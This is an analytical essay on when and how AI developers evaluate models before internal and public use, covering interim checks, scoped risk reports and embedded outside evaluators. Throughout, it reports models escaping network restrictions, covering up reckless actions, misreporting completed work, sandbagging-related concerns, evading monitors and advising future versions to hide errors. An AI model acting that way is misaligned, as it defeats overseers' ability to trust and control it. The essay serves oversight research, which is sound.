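Critics still disputed what the results meant. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that one set of test material was partly public, though it considers contamination from it unlikely. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that a company that means "better on the evals" should say so rather than claim that the model is better aligned. Holding out test material doesn't resolve that criticism if the model behaves well because it recognises new tests as tests. Realistic simulations help more with that problem.

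A held-out test also loses its value if the company keeps using it to choose between checkpoints, because the company can pick one that passed by luck even if no test prompt enters the training data. One remedy is to limit how often the company uses a test to make decisions, and to record every run, including failures. Developers can keep using old tests to check that known faults haven't returned, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks from earlier testing, but they need new tests for the final decision.

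Another remedy is to make the test harder to pass by luck. To keep the chance of any pass among ten bad checkpoints at 10%, each one must have only about a 1% chance of passing. Suppose a bad checkpoint fails once in every 1,000 trials, and passing means having no failures. The company would then need about 4,600 trials per checkpoint instead of 2,300. Doubling the length of the test is worthwhile because it removes most of the lucky passes, but a model that has learned the answers would pass the longer test just as easily.

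Outside testers can help with both problems if they keep their prompts private and publish all their results. The developer then can't train on the prompts or choose which result to report. But testers who find a serious fault usually have to show the developer the prompts that exposed it. Once the developer has used those prompts to fix the model, the testers need new ones to check the next checkpoint.

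## Interim assessments and what they can miss

Testers may need weeks to prepare new tests, while a developer may want its own staff to start using a new checkpoint the same day. An interim assessment is a short, openly incomplete assessment that supports a limited decision until the full assessment is done. Testers answer a narrow question, such as whether the model is likely to damage the company's own systems over the next two weeks. Based on the answer, the company might let 50 engineers use the model on work that someone can easily undo. This permission lapses on a set date or after a set event, such as a serious incident or the arrival of a new checkpoint.

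A hurried full review might use the same tests as an interim assessment and take just as long, but it ends in a much larger claim. Two days of testing provides little evidence that a model is safe to release, but it might be enough to justify letting a small, monitored group use the model until the end of the month. A company can also turn an interim assessment into a hurried full review by later widening the permission without more testing.

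### The case for checking before internal use

In January 2025, most AI companies' safety policies focused on testing before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this approach to crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mainly endangers people once customers are driving it. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model itself could sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR wanted companies to keep their pre-release tests and, at a minimum, also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

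An interim assessment can address only part of METR's concern. If a permission lapses, staff stop using the model and the danger from using it ends, but the company still has the weights and someone can still steal them. METR therefore also asked companies to secure their weights before developing more powerful models.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, went further in a statement that Axios quoted in July 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, because a smart, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or the company's own tests. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. A check before internal use would have come too late, because the test itself was the dangerous activity. Testers need a secure environment before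 they can safely run even a short assessment.

Less dramatic failures may be harder to notice. Companies increasingly use their internal models to write the code for the next ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model could quietly alter experimental results or steer researchers towards dead ends. Researchers don't know the right answer in advance, so a slightly wrong result may not look suspicious.

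### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They could immediately use an early version in agentic tools, which let a model run commands and edit files with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that in February 2026 Anthropic added a step to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

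For 24 hours, Anthropic let only a small testing group use the first deployable version and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

An automated auditor probed the model's behaviour in many invented situations, and the team repeated this while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Other tests measured how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it was hiding dangerous abilities, and how much reasoning it could do without writing it down. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding work and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

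The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead, which Anthropic's research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

The check also found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up, and on hard mathematics problems it sometimes submitted proofs it knew were wrong. It could also reason without writing anything down, which made it more plausible that it could plan something harmful without leaving a readable trace.

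Anthropic calls the exercise "a coarse go/no-go check on the most acute misalignment risks", but the permission that followed was much broader than that limited question. Once the block was lifted, the model was available for widespread internal use, including in the agentic tools. Anthropic's account of the check also gives no date or event at which the permission would end, so the permission was only partly interim.

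### What staff found afterwards

A few dozen significant incidents occurred during internal use, including the reckless actions and cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. Anthropic found that the 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored use. The company acknowledged that it hadn't known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

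Anthropic gives several reasons. The behaviours tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, and the automated auditor had trouble faking such sessions convincingly. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, so the team would have needed a large number of sessions to see them. Only a few people had access, so the model encountered less varied work. With only a day available, testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

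More time would have let the team run more sessions and look for subtler problems, but it wouldn't have made the auditor better at imitating real work. With an extra week of the same tests, the team might have reached the same answer with more confidence.

Rare failures are difficult to detect in any small assessment. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. Suppose a company runs 5,000 tasks in a one-day check, then gives the model to either 50 or 2,000 staff, who each assign it 20 tasks per working day for two weeks. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure, assuming failures are independent and equally likely in tests and real work.

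| | Tasks | If 1 task in 10,000 fails | If 1 task in 100,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day check | 5,000 | 39% | 5% |
| Two weeks, 50 staff | 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| Two weeks, 2,000 staff | 400,000 | Almost 100% | 98% |

With the rarer failure, a two-week pilot is not much better than the one-day check. Giving the model to all 2,000 staff would almost certainly reveal the problem, but only because the failure would happen about four times on average. Restricting access limits the damage but delays the discovery. Testers can reduce this trade-off by finding situations that trigger the failure much more often than ordinary work does. For Mythos Preview, the tests were worse than real work at triggering the most concerning behaviours, so the chance of catching them was lower than this kind of calculation suggests.

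However, monitoring could not have replaced the check. If the model had been willing to steal its own weights, one successful attempt might have been enough to do the damage, and monitoring internal use would have revealed the problem far too late. The check gave reasonable evidence about that danger, but monitoring was a better source of evidence about reckless behaviour in everyday work.

Anthropic still thought the check was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that testers wouldn't spend part of the 24 hours fixing technical problems. It was also building more tests that run inside the software its staff use. This second change is more important because it addresses the mismatch between the auditor's invented sessions and real ones.

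It is unclear whether later models received the same check, or what it found. In September, Anthropic reported that internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and that the model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. Finding these problems in internal use doesn't by itself mean the repairs failed, because a better check may have caught other faults before staff received the model.

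Drawing a broader lesson from the February check, outside readers Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before deployment remains necessary but can't be the main means of control. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and "recurrent authorization", in which a company has to keep renewing a model's permission to operate. They also note that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, which makes a good result in a short check less reassuring.

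### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI had a similar surprise with a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had become known in May 2026 for disproving a geometry conjecture. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal use of the model after failures that existing tests had missed.

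Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour looking for a way around its network restrictions, then published results it had been told to share only inside the company. A half-hour test would probably have recorded good behaviour. In other cases, each action looked acceptable on its own, but together they produced something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's safeguards had been checking actions one at a time.

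OpenAI used the failures to write new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reviewed the whole session and could pause it until the user had looked at what was happening.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The model may not repeat its actions in a replay, so this was a weaker test than it may appear. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

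Like Anthropic, OpenAI learned about the most important failures from staff using the model. But OpenAI initially permitted narrower use, and it withdrew that permission when incidents showed that the original assessment no longer supported it. Pausing access is easier when few people depend on a model. OpenAI restored access based on tests that resembled the observed failures, which is better than repeating the tests the model had already passed.

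Several weeks of successful use is still limited evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that monitors may miss them. Internal use also reflects how OpenAI's researchers work, so the results may not apply to customers. If safeguards block the model before it can finish an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done without them.

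### Reviews at each stage

The safety reviews OpenAI described in November 2026, one before internal use and another before external release, must address different dangers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model in internal use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

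Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily a monitor can follow its behaviour. Some tests target specific failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of internal coding work to measure the model's general tendencies, much as Anthropic did during its 24-hour check. OpenAI then monitors all internal use of its frontier models. Before public release, it runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour. Outside groups also test its most capable models at this stage.

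Under this arrangement, reviewers can answer a narrower question at each stage than whether the model is safe. A company's own Safety Advisory Group may be able to judge the first move, but outsiders contribute little if they test only before the second. That leaves some of METR's 2025 argument unanswered, because METR counted internal use among the situations that already put the public at risk. OpenAI has since agreed to let several outside organisations assess models during training and internal use.

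Stage reviews require another decision before internal access becomes public access. They may still allow internal access to continue for months based on the first review, or to extend to a new checkpoint that has never been reviewed.

### Preliminary findings and refusals

Outside evaluators can also report partial results, as METR did when it shared preliminary findings on GPT-5 with OpenAI before the release. Such findings can arrive in time to change a decision. For example, if an evaluator has finished its capability tests but not its analysis of cheating, it can report the scores and explain whether the missing analysis might raise or lower them.

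The recipient of an interim assessment has to keep its qualifications when passing it on. "We have found no dangerous capability so far" can easily become "METR found no dangerous capability" by the time a senior manager reads it. The evaluator can reduce this risk by naming the decision its evidence can support. For example, METR's work on o1-preview ended before METR could estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it could establish some things the model was able to do but couldn't have supported a permission that depended on the model lacking an ability.

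Apollo Research decided that its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't enough even for a partial verdict. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's system card for the model, attributes this to the model's high awareness of being tested. That fits Apollo's explanation that it would need significant time to develop further experiments. If a model often recognises an evaluator's tests, running more of them doesn't make the answer much clearer, so the evaluator has to design situations that the model is less likely to recognise as tests.

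According to the critique, Anthropic treated Apollo's refusal as a minor procedural matter when it should have been a serious warning. The refusal was important because it meant that a leading evaluator's usual methods no longer worked well on a new model. But it wasn't evidence that Opus 4.6 was misaligned, and Anthropic also based the launch decision on its own alignment assessment, which covered sabotage, test awareness and several other subjects.

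If a company plans to release a model unless an evaluator objects, the evaluator's refusal to give a verdict has the same effect as a pass. If the company requires a positive finding from an outsider, a refusal delays the release or narrows it. A company that chooses its rule after hearing from the evaluator can pick the one that lets it proceed, so it would be better to decide beforehand what happens if the evaluator can't reach a conclusion.

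An evaluator needs to be free to publish what it couldn't assess. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo plans to include its limitations and the questions it couldn't assess in its forthcoming reports on OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

### Keeping a temporary permission temporary

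One objection to interim assessments is that the pass becomes permanent by default. After two weeks, staff have built their work around the model, so the burden of argument shifts from those who want to grant access to those who want to remove it. The full review may also seem less urgent because nothing has gone wrong. The company can end up relying indefinitely on a test designed to support no more than two weeks of use.

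OpenAI's pause shows that this isn't inevitable. No law required the pause, and an employee known as roon, quoted by Transformer, called the withdrawn model well loved and said that pausing it had slowed internal work. But OpenAI acted after serious incidents, and the objection is mainly about cases where no incident occurs or nobody notices one. Outsiders also couldn't have checked at the time, because OpenAI didn't disclose the most prominent incident until at least ten weeks after it happened.

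The simplest protection is to give the permission an expiry date, after which the company's systems automatically cut off access to the model. A calendar reminder for a meeting is much weaker, because people can postpone the meeting and keep using the model. Anyone who wants to extend the permission should have to present evidence that didn't exist when the company granted it. Otherwise, staff could renew the permission every fortnight by resubmitting the original test results.

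In the invented timeline, after a one-day check in week 0, the company might let 50 engineers use checkpoint A until the end of week 2. If they give it 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, and assuming the monitors would have caught one, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000 fail seriously. That could justify another two weeks for the same engineers, but it would hardly justify giving A to all 2,000 staff, because at 20 tasks each per day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 12 serious failures every day.

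When the company saves checkpoint B in week 4, the permission for A shouldn't automatically carry over to B. The company can run another one-day check on B and add tests based on anything that went wrong with A. If B passes, engineers can move to it while the full review of A continues. None of these short checks would authorise the release of C in week 8.

A permission should end before its expiry date if a serious incident occurs. It may also need to end early if the model gets a new tool or wider access to the company's systems, because the interim assessment may no longer cover what the model can do. For example, an assessment of a model that could only read source code provides little support for letting the model change that code.

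A rule for pausing work after an alert needs a default for uncertain cases, because staff rarely know straight away whether an alert is serious. OpenAI adopted one in August 2026, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it. The rule first covered training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra.

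The default also has to work in practice. On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule covered that training run, staff appear to have missed the deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so most of any remaining delay would come from people deciding whether to give that instruction.

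The team using a model is in a good position to explain its benefits, but it also has the most to lose if access ends, so someone outside the team should decide whether to approve renewals. It would also help to limit the number of renewals, so that after two or three, for example, the company would have to finish the full review or withdraw the model.

Strict expiry rules can interrupt safety research as well as other work, and if renewals come up too often, reviewers may start approving them without much thought. Expiry dates are most valuable where a mistake would be hard to reverse, so a company could reasonably choose longer periods for a model that works in a closed environment than for one that can change its own monitoring software.

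The law does little to impose such rules. As of July 2026, California's SB 53, the only state law on frontier AI safety then in effect, required developers to consider whether their safeguards were adequate before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. The largest developers also had to report on the risks of internal use every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule." Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, quoted in Transformer, pointed out that the law set no minimum standard for safety practices. Developers submitted these reports to the state privately, so outsiders couldn't see whether a company kept relying on an old assessment.

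OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a stronger default for training, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run that started safely would still need a current safety argument to continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. If they were extended to internal deployment, staff would lose access to a model when its safety argument went out of date, even if nothing had gone wrong.

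## Assessments that cover several models, a period or a company

A company can replace a checkpoint within days, but it usually takes longer to change its monitoring, its security or the way it trains models. If a review of one checkpoint would go out of date before reviewers could finish it, they can assess these slower-changing practices instead. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to do this: many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. A model that would be safe under close supervision may be dangerous in a company whose monitors miss half of the model's internal use.

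A scoped assessment states in advance which models, uses or period its conclusion covers. It might cover every future model that meets a list of conditions, all the models a company used in a certain month, or a training method.

### Covering models that don't exist yet

Anthropic spent about six months on its pilot sabotage report for Claude Opus 4. It left out most of what it had learned after the model's release, so that the same reasoning could apply to a new model that nobody had used yet (Anthropic, 2025).

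The report doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people or everyday faults such as flattering the user. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations. Anthropic then went through the nine routes to catastrophe, from planting weaknesses in code to influencing decisions in a major government, and concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

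Some of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without arousing the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could write private notes, but never when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, because it kept mentioning the harmful task there.

Even a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so Anthropic didn't assume that later models would be equally safe. It listed 13 claims that the argument relied on, each with examples of events that would put the claim in doubt. The table summarises seven of these claims. The timings in the last column are inferred from the nature of each event and don't come from Anthropic.

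| The argument assumes that | Example of an event that would put this in doubt | When the company could know |
|---|---|---|
| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit | Staff receive a newly fine-tuned model without one | Before deployment |
| Models improve gradually | A model gets five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model, or an equivalent jump in pretraining | Before training |
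| The audit methods still work | Reasoning improves by three months of early-2025 frontier progress or more | After capability tests |
| The model isn't hiding its ability | Its scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning, then fall without explanation | During training, if someone tests the checkpoints |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a sensitive setting | At any time, if someone counts |
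| Stealing the weights is difficult | A similarly capable model manages to do it | After a test or a theft |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does | When someone finds out |

Anthropic still has to audit nearly all new models, except for small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it doesn't expect to affect alignment. But if a new model comes from the same base model and similar training, the audit can be light. Anthropic suggests an automated auditor, a test of whether the model resorts to blackmail, a review of the training data, and SHADE-Arena. If the findings are similar to those for Opus 4, or less worrying, Anthropic expects the report to cover the new model.

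Anthropic worked through the list of 13 claims for Claude Opus 4.1, a moderate improvement on Opus 4. It ran a light audit and found no major new reason for concern. For six of the claims, its only answer was that the release changed nothing. It concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1.

The report covered one model later than Opus 4, but it did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, although both came out before Anthropic finalised it on 26 October 2025. Both recognised tests more often than Opus 4 did, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover them.

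In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the reasoning about scope sufficient and agreed that the risk was also low for Opus 4.1 and for other models that met the conditions. However, its agreement rested partly on some unpublished details about how the two models differed and on Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which it couldn't directly verify. Those estimates help to establish that progress between models was gradual.

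The review also turned up an error that could have affected every covered model. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In a scoped assessment, a mistake like this can affect the conclusions about each new model, not just one checkpoint, until someone checks the original claim.

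### How Anthropic handled Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote a new report for Opus 4.6 instead of extending its pilot report to cover the model. The company had promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult judgements about whether each one had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 reuses much of the pilot's structure but examines eight routes to catastrophe instead of nine. It omits the route in which a model leaks information to harm its developer. In the pilot, Anthropic had called that route the least well controlled of the nine, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

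The list still has 13 conditions, but some have changed. Anthropic added one about whether its monitoring and security would still contain a new model, and gave a SHADE-Arena score above 60% as a clear reason for concern. It removed the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. It also relaxed the rule for small-scale use before an audit is complete. In the pilot, a person had to supervise any action with real-world effects. The new version accepts "meaningful oversight or monitoring", which an automated system might provide.

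METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 but only "mostly" agreed that the risk would be low for other models in scope. METR wanted Anthropic to restore the condition it had dropped. One of the eight routes is sabotage inside another AI developer, and the argument that this risk is low would be much weaker if that developer used Claude heavily without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic might have struggled to meet the old condition, because it expected some other frontier developers to make substantial use of Opus 4.6. That difficulty would be a reason to revise the argument about those developers, but without the condition, Anthropic is no longer prompted to do so.

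Whether a model passes the SHADE-Arena trigger's 60% limit could depend on how well someone ran the test. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 probably scored lower than reported. METR expected that more training could bring out higher scores.

METR also questioned how much anyone could infer about a model from its predecessor. Opus 4.6 was released only about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Anthropic argued that the two were similar enough for the older model's good record to be reassuring. After seeing unpublished details of the training, METR thought the differences might be too large for that record to provide strong assurance.

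Both versions of the list measure a model's improvement in reasoning against three months of early-2025 progress. Models reach that limit sooner if progress speeds up. In its later 11-week study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If their reasoning also improved 1.9 times as fast, they would reach the three-month limit in about seven weeks, roughly the length of a thorough review.

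### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, because manufacturers often want to retrain the AI after the devices reach the market. A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again each time.

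FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and it wants to add support for a new scanner. Its plan might require 2,000 scans from the new machine and set a minimum detection rate. The company can release the retrained software under the plan as long as it reaches that rate without getting worse on older machines. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

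An AI company could adopt part of this approach by agreeing with reviewers in advance to fine-tune a model to follow formatting instructions better, rerun certain tests, and release the result only if the scores stay within set limits. The reviewers would then have approved a procedure, so the exact checkpoint would matter less.

The FDA's plans cover only the changes they list, while Anthropic's conditions cover any new model unless a listed problem occurs. The FDA's approach is safer when nobody can predict all the ways a change might cause harm, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model, because the developer wants broad improvement and often can't specify what the model will learn. For example, a general-purpose model trained on programming might become good at hacking, whereas software trained to find bleeding in scans is unlikely to.

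The scanner software is also easier to test. Its manufacturer can compare the results with confirmed diagnoses, and the software won't detect that it's being tested and change its behavior. Finally, a regulator decides whether the manufacturer's plan is good enough and can act if the company doesn't follow it. Anthropic decided for itself that Opus 4.1 met its conditions, although it asked METR to check.

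### One month at four companies

In November 2025, METR (2025) described a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole. The first attempt covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* doesn't depend on any particular release. If a company introduced a new model halfway through the month, METR wanted to understand that model too.

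Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence around whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

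METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the ability to make them hard to shut down. This conclusion is about an earlier month, so a new model on 17 March couldn't make it false. It does become less useful for decisions about current models.

METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grew about 1.4-fold in those 64 days. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the next window opens on 1 December, the horizon will have grown about 4.4-fold at the same rate since the first window closed. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, so the first report will be of little use for judging the risk by the time of the second.

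METR could reduce this gap by repeating the exercise every three months, but each round takes a lot of work from METR and the companies' staff. It could also repeat only the parts most likely to have changed. A company's most capable model will probably change from one quarter to the next, while its monitoring arrangements may stay much the same.

The companies had no right to approve the final publication, so METR had more independence than in some of its other work. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five months later, although Anthropic made no redactions.

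The Frontier Risk Report still had significant limits, most of which METR disclosed. Any company could have left partway through without METR telling the public. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't important to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

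These compromises may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But letting companies leave silently creates a selection problem, because the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave. All four stayed this time, but if one leaves a future assessment, readers won't know whether it ran out of staff time or disliked the findings.

### Reports on a schedule

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, Risk Reports similarly cover all the models that are public when a report comes out, and some internal ones. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of the August 2026 report using only the report itself, and published their review 97 days after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. METR had access to extensive unpublished data for its November review of another part. Neither review was quick, but the fixed cut-off date lets readers see exactly which models each conclusion is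 about.

California's SB 53 requires regular reports on internal use, which also cover a period. The state can learn about a model from these reports before the public knows it exists. But the law requires only a summary of any assessment the developer has made, so a report may contain little if the developer has assessed little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

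The European code of practice focuses on individual models but also requires some scheduled updates. Companies must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would stop holding, and update their report if they have reason to think the argument has been seriously weakened. For their most capable models on the market, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The report should explain how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. But the first report is due when a company puts a model on the European market, so a model that stays inside the company may never appear in one.

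### The dispute over 24 February

Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company published its first Risk Report with it. Staff began using Claude Mythos Preview the same day. The report's argument about automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and some outside readers asked why it didn't cover Mythos Preview.

Under the policy, a Risk Report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The readers argued that Anthropic must already have suspected this, because large gains during training had led it to hold its first 24-hour alignment review. In Anthropic's defence, a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous, and the review had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. So Anthropic may, in good faith, not have made that determination by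 24 February.

That defence exposes a weakness in the rule. Anthropic later acknowledged that when staff received the early versions, it hadn't known how much risk they posed. If a report has to cover only the internal models that a company has found to be riskier, the company can leave a model out because it doesn't know enough about it. The rule would be stronger if it covered every widely used internal model unless the company could show that the model adds no significant risk.

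Some readers also wondered whether Anthropic had delayed internal use of the model to keep it out of the report. There is no good evidence for this, and the timing would have been a strange choice, because waiting until 25 February would have left no doubt about which came first.

The 30-day deadline in version 3.4 of the policy has a similar weakness, because the period starts only when the company judges that a model poses significantly greater risks. A company that is slow to reach that judgement gets more time. If the 30 days had started when staff first received Mythos Preview, the analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published the system card.

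METR avoided most of this argument by assessing a period and asking for each company's most capable internal models. Mythos Preview entered internal use eight days after the period began, so METR could cover it without Anthropic first determining that it was riskier.

### Assessing how models are trained

If a company makes ten checkpoints with the same training method, reviewers may learn something about all ten from a finding about the method. Anthropic used this kind of argument in the Opus 4.6 report when it claimed that any model it trained in the near future under its standard practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

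Part of the evidence came from an inspection of the training tasks. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its full training code and asked it to rate each reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power or pursue sweeping changes in the world. No environment scored above 18. METR learned that the scan failed on 4% of the environments, but Anthropic had people check that these didn't look worse than the rest.

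This conclusion holds only while the training stays similar. If the company adds long tasks that reward a model for acquiring resources, the old ratings won't cover models trained on them. Anthropic also warned that it couldn't use the argument to declare all its future models safe, because the argument depends on a similar earlier model that many people have used for important work without seeing warning signs.

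OpenAI found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Testers who examined only the final model might have found the same behaviour, but they couldn't have seen when it started or which training tasks had rewarded it.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to carry out embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work closely with the company's staff and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators get access to training checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and some of the researchers responsible.

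Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model working against attempts to align or control it or its successors:

- training didn't encourage subversion
- strong tests can't bring it out
- models haven't attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

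The design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This helps with timing, because different claims go out of date for different reasons. A finding about internal use stays true of the period it covers. A finding that training didn't encourage subversion could apply to later checkpoints, but only while OpenAI keeps rewarding the same things. The claim about strong tests is the most vulnerable to a new checkpoint because, at a four-month doubling time, the time horizon of the best models would double while Apollo was at OpenAI.

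METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample from its checkpoints and read its monitoring records. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right subjects. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

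Critics think the access is too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. As thezvi points out, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

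Limits on publication may matter as much. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so outsiders may learn little about the models that most need this kind of assessment.

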